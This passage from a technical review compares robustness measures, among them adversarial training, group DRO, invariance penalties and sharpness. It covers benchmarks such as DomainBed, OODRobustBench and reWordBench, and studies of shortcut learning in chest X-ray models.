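Domain-wise adversarial training was clearly better than ERM only on Coloured MNIST, and that advantage almost disappeared with a single training environment. The two methods otherwise differed by at most half a point, while the uncertainty on NICO was more than 1.5 points for each. In a separate test with random backgrounds, domain-wise adversarial training scored 72.6% and ERM 71.9%.

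Group DRO and Wasserstein DRO both did worse than ERM on the three photographic or stylistic tests. Group DRO's protection against mixtures of known groups and Wasserstein DRO's protection against small movements of the data did not carry over to the new environments. Xin and colleagues' main experiments did not measure accuracy under attack, so they do not show whether domain-wise adversarial training also makes networks more robust to attack.

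### Which effects repeat

Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2 adversarial training increased reliance on backgrounds in every background test they ran, but the tests share one collection of ImageNet networks, so they are not independent replications. The effect of ℓ∞ training varied with the dataset, as their regression model suggests it should. Xin and colleagues also found that the effect of ordinary adversarial training varied. It was slightly less accurate than ERM on Coloured MNIST and NICO and slightly more accurate on PACS.

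The finding that balancing the groups improves worst-group accuracy is more secure for Waterbirds, since separate research teams obtained it with different methods. Group DRO's additional benefit depends on the data. It was large on MultiNLI in both studies that tested it, but uncertain on Waterbirds after careful tuning. SAM consistently improved resistance to small attacks, but the gain on CIFAR-10 ranged from 2 to 27 points depending on the architecture and the SAM radius.

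Invariance penalties helped substantially when researchers built in a spurious correlation that changed between training environments and reversed in the test data. On the natural photographs of NICO and Terra Incognita, IRM and domain-wise adversarial training performed almost the same as ERM. Most of these experiments also used small image networks and changed several settings along with the training objective, so it is hard to say how well a difference in one property predicts a difference in another.

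## Comparisons across many trained models

Most training experiments compare only a few networks, but researchers can also measure two properties across dozens or hundreds of trained networks and compute the correlation. For instance, if flatness and resistance to attack were versions of one property, networks with more of one should have more of the other, whatever their architecture or training. But accuracy, architecture, training settings and pretraining data can raise several measures at once, or raise one and lower another. These factors can therefore produce a correlation without a shared property, or hide a real link when researchers pool very different networks.

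### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two imaginary models. One scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on shifted data, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on both, yet it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5. To separate robustness from accuracy, they fit a curve β that predicts shifted accuracy from standard accuracy, using only networks with ordinary training, and define

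effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on standard data)

A positive value means that a network is more accurate under the shift than an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy. A training method can produce a positive value even while lowering accuracy under the shift, if it also lowers standard accuracy enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy under the shift when the method is applied to a given network.

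"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. These included 78 networks with ordinary training and 86 with a method meant to increase robustness, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. Some conditions used altered images, while others used natural shifts, which are unmodified photographs collected in a new way. For example, ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the procedure that produced the ImageNet test set.

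For the ordinary networks, standard accuracy closely predicted accuracy under natural shifts. The share of variation that the fit explained, r², was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, and 0.95 and 0.83 on two sets of video frames. This pattern is now called accuracy on the line. Two measures of robustness can therefore correlate strongly across networks simply because both rise with accuracy.

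### Attacks and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues measured how well models performed on ImageNetV2, a set of newly collected photographs, after controlling for accuracy. This measure, called effective robustness, was almost uncorrelated with resistance to attack (−0.05) and had a correlation of 0.24 with resistance to corruptions such as noise and blur.

Video was an exception. The test score came from the worst frame among neighbouring frames that look nearly the same to people, and picking that frame resembles searching for a small adversarial perturbation. Adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video dataset and 4.9 on the other. But for ResNet-50-type networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second, because it reduced overall accuracy so much.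 This fits the equivalence between adversarial training and a form of DRO that protects only against shifts that change every picture a little.

Not every large change followed the ImageNetV2 pattern. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, one adversarially trained network had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart. The correlation of −0.05 therefore may not hold for natural shifts in general.

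Training on more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts. In the best case it reduced the drop in accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but some networks trained on far more data gained nothing. Taori and colleagues' collection had no networks trained with DRO, because they knew of none for ImageNet, so it provides no evidence about training for the worst group.

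### Attacks on shifted pictures

A network may resist attacks on ordinary images but not on images from a new source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested this on 706 networks, most of them adversarially trained, in about 60,700 evaluations. They used 23 distribution shifts and six attacks not used in training. An earlier RobustBench analysis found a linear trend, but it covered only 39 networks and three shifts.

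Li and colleagues found that, for most data shifts, accuracy on ordinary pictures predicted accuracy on shifted ones, and accuracy under attack on ordinary pictures predicted accuracy under attack on shifted ones, with R² above 0.9 in both cases. But on CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy did not predict accuracy under attack on shifted pictures, nor did accuracy under attack predict accuracy on shifted pictures without an attack. On ImageNet, these correlations were weak. The high R² values therefore show that each property carries over to similar data, but they do not show that the two properties are the same.

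Models that are more robust to one kind of adversarial attack are not always more robust to others. Robustness to attacks under one norm and budget predicted robustness under other norms and budgets fairly well (R² above 0.7). On CIFAR-10, however, robustness to ℓ∞ attacks was almost uncorrelated with robustness to an attack that limits perceptual difference or to one that moves pixels.

The most extreme cases show that a network can be robust to distribution shift without being robust to attack. CARD-Deck, which then led RobustBench's leaderboard for corrupted pictures, reached 83.5% accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 pictures but only 0.5% when they were also attacked. A standard adversarially trained network reached 64.6% and 30.2% respectively. Li and colleagues also tested a network that combined training against several attacks with REx, an invariance method that penalises differences in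 risk between environments, treating each type of attack as an environment. Its accuracy on shifted pictures under attack was 26.2%, lower than the standard adversarially trained network's 30.2%, although the two networks differed in more than the invariance penalty.

Li and colleagues extended their fitted lines to a hypothetical network with perfect robustness on ordinary images. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks would be only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. This is a long extrapolation, since the best CIFAR-10 network in the benchmark reached 70.7% on ordinary images. For shifts such as fog and noise, the fit also got worse when they excluded the weaker networks, so the trend is least reliable among the strongest ones.

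### Flatness of the adversarial loss

The strongest correlation between flatness and another kind of robustness comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*. They measured how much the loss on attacked pictures rises when the weights change at random:

E_ν[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; w + ν), y) ] − max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y)

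Here δ is the attack, limited to 8/255 per pixel, and ν is a random change of up to half the size of each layer's weights. Because ν scales with each layer's weights, rescaling the layers does not change the result. The attack is recomputed for the changed weights, and the measure averages over pictures.

Across many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, flatter networks tended to have lower loss on attacked test images. This measure of flatness, which uses random changes to the weights, had a Pearson correlation of 0.85 and a Spearman rank correlation of 0.87 with that loss. The Pearson correlation was only 0.54 when the measure used the worst change to the weights instead.

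Much of the relation between flatness and robustness may come from overfitting. In long adversarial training, the loss on attacked training images keeps falling, but the loss on attacked test images eventually starts to rise. The minimum becomes sharper at the same time. Stutz and colleagues report an average error under attack of 54.3% for the most robust group of methods and 61.0% for the least robust. When they stopped each training run at its best point, the averages for the same groups were 53.6% and 54.4%. The gap shrank from 6.7 points to 0.8, so flatness may mostly have reflected how far each network had overfitted.

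Confidence may also contribute, because the loss on attacked pictures enters both measures and is very high for confident mistakes. Label smoothing, which discourages confident predictions, cut the flatness measure from 1.21 to 0.65 but reduced error under attack only from 62.8% to 61.2%. Still, published networks from RobustBench, all trained with early stopping, were both flatter and more robust than those Stutz and colleagues trained, even though their architectures differed.

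### Flatness of the ordinary loss

In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether flatness of the ordinary loss predicts accuracy on new data, including shifted data. They measured adaptive sharpness, which rescaling does not affect, and compared it with error across every pair of networks using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the sharper network in a pair always has the higher error, −1 if it always has the lower error, and near 0 if there is no pattern.

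They found no general advantage for flat minima in three collections:

- Among 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation was close to zero or negative, both on ordinary test pictures and under shift.
- Among 72 versions of CLIP, a network pretrained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet, flatter networks consistently had higher error on renditions, sketches and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A.
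- Among 50 versions of the language model BERT trained on MultiNLI, the correlation was never above 0.04 and sometimes slightly negative.

The BERT result is especially informative because these networks differed only in random seed. They did about equally well on MultiNLI, but their error ranged from 45% to 95% on one part of HANS, a test in which common shortcuts fail. Flatness did not help distinguish the networks that relied on the shortcut from those that did not.

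For CLIP, flatness and error under shift may have risen together because of the learning rate, without either causing the other. Higher learning rates produced flatter minima, but they also moved the network further from its pretrained features, which are more robust to shifts.

To test simpler conditions, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation, sharper networks had higher test error. When they pooled all the ResNets, the correlation between sharpness and test error was 0.30 for one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 for another. The transformers showed no strong positive relation even within groups that shared the same augmentation, and the pattern was even less clear on corrupted images.

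A small linear model shows why no measure of flatness can suit all data. Its predictor has weights β, each the product of two trainable numbers. With suitable scaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the absolute values of β, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. The predictor β = (1, 0, 0, 0) is flatter on average than β = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), with a sum of 1 rather than 2, but it is sharper in the worst case, with a largest value of 1 rather than 0.5. Average sharpness suits data in which only a few features matter, and worst-case sharpness suits data in which many do.

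Stutz and colleagues' findings are compatible with those of Andriushchenko and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Stutz and colleagues related flatness of the adversarial loss to adversarial loss on new images from the same source, mostly for convolutional networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Andriushchenko and colleagues related flatness of the ordinary loss to ordinary error, including on shifted data, mostly for transformers. Stutz and colleagues write that flatness of the ordinary loss cannot be expected to correlate with resistance to attack. Their figure of 0.85 is evidence that flatness helps to predict how well adversarial training generalises, which is a much narrower claim than that flat networks are robust.

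### Varying one setting at a time

Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* to reduce the problem of pooling. They trained three types of small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of optimiser, learning rate, batch size and other settings. For each network they computed about 40 measures from the original data, then tested it on CIFAR-10-C, which contains corrupted pictures, and CIFAR-10-P, which contains sequences of gradually changing perturbations. The outcome was the gap between accuracy on the training pictures and on the altered ones.

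They computed Kendall's correlation only among networks that differed in a single setting, then averaged the results. For the twelve sharpness measures together, the averages were small, ranging from 0.03 to 0.17 on CIFAR-10-C and from 0.11 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10-P, depending on the type of network. For one type of network, sharpness had almost no relation to the gap on ordinary test pictures (−0.02) but had its highest correlations on altered ones. Success on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to which measure will work under shift.

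A second test used each measure to choose one network from each of 26 candidate sets, and scored each choice by its normalised regret. The regret is 0 if the chosen network has the smallest gap in the set and 1 if it has the largest. For example, if the gaps run from 20 to 40 points, choosing a network with a gap of 23 gives a regret of 0.15.

| Choose the network with | Average regret | 95% interval |
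|---|---|---|
| Lowest sharpness, scaled by distance from the initial weights | 0.132 | 0.084–0.188 |
| Smallest loss gradient with respect to the pixels | 0.135 | 0.088–0.189 |
| Lowest sharpness | 0.144 | 0.097–0.196 |
| Highest accuracy on ordinary validation pictures | 0.178 | 0.111–0.255 |
| Random choice | 0.394 | 0.360–0.426 |

Sharpness was clearly better than chance, but the intervals do not show a difference between it and plain validation accuracy. The pixel gradient did equally well, which is some evidence of a link between sensitivity to attacks and sensitivity to corruptions, though the benchmark did not include attacks.

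A network can have a small gap by doing badly on both sets. That matters little in this table, which includes only networks with a training cross-entropy of at most 0.01. A misclassified picture has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, or 0.69, so these networks misclassify at most 1.4% of their training pictures, and the gap depends almost entirely on accuracy on the altered pictures. But Nakai and colleagues did not fix this threshold in advance, and some of their other comparisons change without it. They also caution that the results may not extend to natural shifts, larger datasets or transformers.

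### DomainBed and the choice of settings

The main large study of invariance compares training methods rather than measuring a property of each network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a testbed called DomainBed with nine methods and seven image datasets, each divided into environments. They trained on all but one environment and tested on the remaining one. They tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and repeated the whole experiment three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

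The result depended on which of three methods Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used to choose among the 20 combinations of settings. The first uses validation pictures from the training environments. The second leaves out each training environment in turn and picks the settings that do best on the ones left out. The third uses validation pictures from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this third method an oracle and do not regard it as a valid benchmark, because nobody has those pictures in practice. The table gives average accuracy in the test environments.

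| Choice of settings | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | ERM, Coloured MNIST | IRM, Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Left-out training environments | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test environment (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat the average of carefully tuned ERM by more than one point, however the settings were chosen. IRM's small lead under the oracle comes entirely from Coloured MNIST. On the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% and IRM averages 69.0%. The oracle scores on Coloured MNIST for ERM, IRM and group DRO are identical to those Xin and colleagues report, so IRM's large advantage in their comparison depends on access to the test environment.

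If a spurious feature predicts the label in every training environment, it also does so in their validation images, so choosing settings on those images favours networks that use the feature. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) gives this as a major reason for the low scores of many methods in DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had already argued that a method without a way of choosing its settings is incomplete. Both points seem right. DomainBed shows that invariance methods gave users little benefit under realistic tuning, but not that invariant features are useless.

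The available environments matter as much as the method. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022), the standard methods did well in the two similar environments of Coloured MNIST and badly in the one with reversed colours. Adding another environment with a similar correlation did not fix this, but adding one with a reversed correlation brought the worst accuracy much closer to the typical one. Averaging over test environments hides these differences. DomainBed also did not check whether IRM's features were invariant. IRM can miss the invariant features even with unlimited data, so DomainBed's results don't show whether IRM failed to find them or found them and they didn't help.

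Large pretrained models have since raised the scores. On DomainNet, whose environments include photographs, sketches and clip art, ERM with ResNet-50 reached 41.2% in DomainBed. HyperAI's leaderboard *Domain Generalization On Domainnet* lists CLIP-based methods at 62% to 65.5%. These networks differ from DomainBed's in architecture and pretraining as well as in method, so the gain is not evidence for any particular training objective.

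It may not be evidence of generalisation to new environments either. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) notes that the usual definition of the task does not address pretrained weights, which can leak information about the test environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about training sets collected from the whole web, which cover so many styles that they may already include the supposedly new ones.

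### Does accuracy on the line rule out spurious features?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that better ordinary accuracy nearly always brings better accuracy under shift because the benchmarks lack shifts in spurious correlations that would harm the models, which is what they are supposed to test. They therefore reject the conclusion that spurious features do little harm in practice and that invariance methods have little to fix.

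To illustrate the argument with the bird classifier, suppose model A gets 80% of birds right on matching backgrounds and 60% on mismatched ones, while model B relies more on the background and gets 95% and 40%. The table shows their overall accuracy as the share of matching backgrounds changes.

| Matching backgrounds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data) | 79.0% | 92.3% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 84.0% |
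| 50% | 70.0% | 67.5% |
| 0% | 60.0% | 40.0% |

On a test set where 80% of backgrounds match, model B, which has higher ordinary accuracy, is also more accurate under the shift, so the two models follow accuracy on the line. The order reverses only when fewer than 57% of backgrounds match. B would therefore score higher on a benchmark with milder shifts, even though it depends more on the spurious feature.

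The 80% test set also illustrates a second criticism. Model B is more accurate overall but 20 points less accurate on the fifth of the pictures with mismatched backgrounds. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that averaging over such different examples can create accuracy on the line. In widely used benchmarks, their method, OODSelect, finds coherent subsets of examples where the pattern breaks down. Because it searches for such subsets, its success shows that they exist, but not how often a deployed model would encounter similar data.

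Whether models' accuracies on two test sets fall along a straight line also depends partly on how researchers built the test sets. ImageNet-A contains only photographs that one ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than a ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among more accurate networks each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A.

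These criticisms weaken the case against invariance methods more than they support the methods. They explain why ERM could outperform invariance methods on a benchmark where spurious features remain useful, but researchers still need to show that an invariance method outperforms ERM on data where those features are no longer predictive.

### Associations by pair of properties

In the table, a positive association means that networks with more of the first property tended to have more of the second. DomainBed compared training methods, so its rows give differences in accuracy from ERM instead of correlations.

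| Pair | Association | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after a natural shift | Very strong, positive (r² 0.83 to 1.00) | 78 ordinary ImageNet networks (Taori and colleagues) |
| Resistance to attack and accuracy on new photographs | None (r = −0.05) | ImageNetV2, controlling for accuracy (Taori and colleagues) |
| Resistance to attack and stability across video frames | Positive (4.9 and 6.7 points on average) | Controlling for accuracy; no average gain in accuracy itself for ResNet-50 (Taori and colleagues) |
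| Ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack on shifted pictures | None on CIFAR-10, weak on ImageNet | Adversarially trained networks (Li and colleagues) |
| Flatness of the adversarial loss and low adversarial loss on test pictures | Strong, positive (0.85 for random weight changes, 0.54 for the worst) | Adversarially trained networks, CIFAR-10 (Stutz and colleagues) |
| Flatness and accuracy under natural shift | Negative | 72 versions of CLIP (Andriushchenko and colleagues) |
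| Flatness and accuracy where shortcuts fail | None or slightly negative | 50 versions of BERT differing only in random seed (Andriushchenko and colleagues) |
| Flatness and a small gap on corrupted or perturbed pictures | Weak, positive (0.03 to 0.19) | Small convolutional networks, varying one setting at a time (Nakai and colleagues) |
| Training for invariance (IRM) and accuracy in a new environment | −1.0 point; +0.3 with the oracle | Seven datasets (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) |
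| Training for the worst environment (group DRO) and accuracy in a new one | −1.5 points; −0.5 with the oracle | Seven datasets (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz) |

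## Studies of medical and language models in use

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that benchmarks lack the shifts that would expose a model's spurious features. Such shifts occur naturally between hospitals, which differ in their patients, scanners and ways of labelling. Most studies of these shifts run models on stored X-rays, so they show what could have gone wrong for patients, not what actually happened to them. They can also be used to check which of the four measures would have predicted the problems.

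### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital. They held out X-rays from a third system, Indiana University's, for testing. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

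The table gives the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random picture with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

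Much of the pooled model's score of 0.931 came from telling the hospitals apart. Within each hospital, it did no better than the model trained there alone. A rule that ignored the picture and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. Another network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai pictures. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right, but removing it would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH picture each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

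The pooled model's score fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 at Indiana, but 0.815 was still the highest of the three Indiana scores. The fall therefore shows that the internal score was inflated, not that pooling made the model worse elsewhere.

To isolate the effect of prevalence, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients with the same overall pneumonia rate. When the rate was 5% in both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 at Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. With those unequal rates, knowing the hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76. The imbalance clearly inflated the score on new patients from the two hospitals, but it is less certain that it lowered the score at Indiana, which had only 39 pneumonia cases. The 95% intervals for the two Indiana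 scores overlap (0.645–0.819 and 0.552–0.730).

Measuring performance separately for each hospital, as one does for worst-group risk, would have exposed the inflated score without any outside data. The invariance test is less useful here because it would reject genuine signs of pneumonia as well as the metal token. Suppose a shadow appears in 60% of pictures with pneumonia and 10% of those without. A patient whose picture shows the shadow then has a 76% chance of having pneumonia at Mount Sinai but a 7% chance at NIH, simply because the disease is more common at Mount Sinai. This difference in prevalence violates Bühlmann's condition that environments must not act directly on the label. Zech and colleagues did not measure resistance to attack or sharpness, and we cannot infer either from their results.

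The comparison between the real hospitals also cannot isolate a cause. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all Indiana patients were outpatients. The labels differed too, since Mount Sinai's counted pneumonia that a radiologist had mentioned only as a possibility.

Training and using a model in one hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish inpatient images from emergency images with 100% accuracy. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8%.

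### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

Early in the pandemic, several research teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; journal version 2021) trained networks in the same way on two datasets. The first combined 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The second had 1,596 positive and 96,270 negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

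DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on either dataset did far worse on the other. The AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 in one direction and from 0.992 to 0.76 in the other, so about half of the advantage over guessing disappeared each time. Using simpler models did not reduce the drop, and neither did counting Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

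DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the features responsible. Maps of influential pixels often highlighted the left and right markers, the edges of the picture and the position of the shoulders. When they swapped the markers between one positive and one negative picture, the negative picture's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to almost 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect.

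This test resembles an adversarial attack, but the minimal adversarial perturbation might not have revealed the same dependence on the marker. Replacing a marker changes a few pixels by much more than the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel, and a network could resist every attack within that budget and still depend on the marker. The replacement is closer to an intervention on one variable that a person can name. It also did not quite change the prediction at a threshold of 50%, so it does not meet the strict definition of an adversarial perturbation.

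Methods based on worst-group risk or invariance would have failed for another reason. In the first dataset, all positive pictures came from one source and all negative pictures from the other. Two of the four groups defined by source and label are therefore empty, so nobody can measure their risk or train on them. If each source is treated as an environment, every feature the sources share fails the invariance test, because the label is always 1 in one environment and always 0 in the other. Janizek similarly says in a 2021 article by the University of Washington's Allen School that methods that reduce weaker confounding do not work when source and disease match perfectly.

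Only external data could reveal that a model relies on shortcuts, and even external data can miss some of them. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a model may use these as shortcuts and still pass an external test. Zech and colleagues give the example of X-rays of a collapsed lung, which often show the chest tube used to treat it. A network that relies on the tube might do well in every hospital but miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

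Later work suggests that careful data collection helps reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that are each built to respond to one kind of shortcut and then tested on separating positive from negative images. The paper reports shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists. It found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals, though these could still contain shortcuts that were not tested.

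It is unclear whether any of the faulty models harmed patients. According to the Allen School, at least one of them, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, though possibly only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because most doctors relied on laboratory tests.

Time can also create a new environment. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from one institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set, which ended in February 2021, and 0.67 on the second, which ran until January 2022. The drop alone is not enough to determine whether the patients, the disease or the way images were taken had changed.

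### Fairness at a second hospital

A model with similar error rates for all patient groups at one hospital may have unequal error rates at another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other datasets from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. They defined the fairness gap as the difference in the share of sick patients the model misses between two groups, which differed in age, sex, race, or sex and race together.

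The gap between groups is related to worst-group risk, but one can fall while the other rises. If a model misses 10% of sick patients in one group and 30% in another, the gap is 20 percentage points. A model that misses 35% in both groups has no gap, but its worst-group miss rate is higher.

With ERM, the gaps were as large as 30 points between age groups. Group DRO and other corrective methods could narrow them at the Boston hospital while keeping a similar AUC. Networks with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere, but networks that were fairer in Boston were often no fairer elsewhere. Across 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group, the correlation between the gap in Boston and the gap elsewhere was negative in five and weakly positive in three. It ranged from −0.50, for collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, to 0.98, for fluid around the lungs and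 age.

A model trained on Stanford images to recognise healthy patients misclassified sick men and women there as healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston a gap opened, as the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Group DRO's guarantee does not cover this case, because the distribution within the groups changed.

The best warning sign at the original hospital, in Boston, was how much information a network's features contained about the patient's group. Choosing the network whose features contained the least gave smaller gaps at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap in Boston. This is some evidence in favor of invariance in how features are distributed across groups. Yang and colleagues did not test causal invariance, which concerns the relation between features and label. They also warn that a model should not ignore an attribute such as sex when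 it is a real cause of disease.

Only two of the six datasets, those from Boston and Stanford, include the patients' race, so researchers cannot calculate worst-group risk by race at the other four sites from the published data.

### External validation since 2025

A systematic review, *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that models lost up to 24% of their specificity (the share of healthy patients they clear) on outside data. Sensitivity, the share of sick patients they detect, mostly stayed above 85%. One possible explanation is that the models were worse at separating sick from healthy patients in the new data. Another is that their scores shifted, so the old threshold flagged too many people.

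The AUC depends only on how a model ranks pictures, so it cannot be used to tell a good threshold from a bad one. Zech and colleagues chose a new threshold for each hospital so that the model would detect 95% of cases. A clinic can do this only if it has labelled pictures of its own. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, a study from 2026, instead tests a product at its default threshold at several centres in two countries, using CT scans as the reference. This is closer to what a hospital would experience after buying the system.

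Averages over diagnoses can also hide a weakness. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings*, a 2026 trial protocol, describes an external test on 1,092 X-rays. The system detected every collapsed lung but only 55% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses air. Its accuracy for atelectasis was still 81%, because it correctly ruled out the condition in most patients who didn't have it. Reporting sensitivity for each diagnosis reveals missed cases that overall accuracy can hide. A real-time trial followed, but its first phase had only 30 cases, too few to establish that the system worked as well in practice.

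Sharpness is a poor way to detect changes of this kind. If a hospital installs a model and doesn't update its weights, the model's sharpness on its training data stays the same even when the patients or scanners change.

### What the measures mean for text

Language models need new versions of most of these measures. A picture can change by a small amount at every pixel, but text changes in whole characters or words, and the number of edits is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. Deleting "no" from "no sign of pneumonia" removes one word and reverses the meaning. Replacing a Latin "e" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same changes the computer's input but not the meaning.

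The formula for worst-group risk is the same for a chatbot, but someone has to define the groups. Language, dialect, topic and type of task are natural choices, but prompts are not labeled with the writer's dialect. There are also many possible groups, so many of them will have few examples.

Pretraining on much of the web makes it less clear what counts as a new environment for invariance, as it does for images. The label can also vary, because two groups of raters may prefer different answers to the same question. The relation between features and label then differs between environments, and no choice of features will make it invariant.

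Sharpness is the easiest measure to apply to language models, because it is measured by changing a model's weights rather than its inputs. But users of a closed model don't have access to the weights. The results for BERT also give little reason to expect sharpness to indicate reliance on shortcuts.

### Reward models under rewording

A reward model scores answers, and developers train language models to produce answers with high scores. A spurious feature in the reward model can do more damage than one in an ordinary classifier, because training pushes the language model towards it. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) tested how stable these scores are by applying 28 kinds of change to RewardBench, a set of prompts with one better and one worse answer each. The changes included paraphrases, typing errors, extra punctuation and some deliberately misleading additions.

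For three of the automatic changes, such as translation into Spanish and back, Wu and colleagues required the original and changed text to have a similarity of at least 0.7, as measured by another language model. This threshold replaces the norm, and that model's mistakes affect which changes meet it. They required only that the reward model score the same answer higher before and after both answers underwent the same kind of change. The scores themselves could change, since even harmless quotation marks can make an answer look worse.

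All ten reward models tested lost accuracy, some to below chance. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original data was no longer the most accurate under 18 of the 28 changes. None of the changes was tailored to a particular model, so an attacker who tailored them could probably reduce accuracy further.

One of the changes reveals a shortcut much like the X-ray markers. In RewardBench's mathematics questions, every correct answer has its result in a box and every wrong one has it under a heading. Swapping the two formats reduced one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Accuracy on the original questions could not have revealed the shortcut, because format always matched correctness.

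Wu and colleagues then trained a reward model with a penalty on the squared difference between its scores for an answer and a paraphrase of that answer. The table shows accuracy with and without the penalty.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, changed text | With penalty, original text | With penalty, changed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
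| Difficult chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the loss from rewording in every row. For safety prompts, though, the model with the penalty was less accurate on both versions, so its smaller loss was no benefit. The training also helped with changes other than paraphrases, which is encouraging, but the reason is unclear. On reasoning prompts, the loss from these other changes fell from 21.9 to 16.6 points, while the loss from paraphrases did not shrink (4.9 points without the penalty and 5.5 with it).

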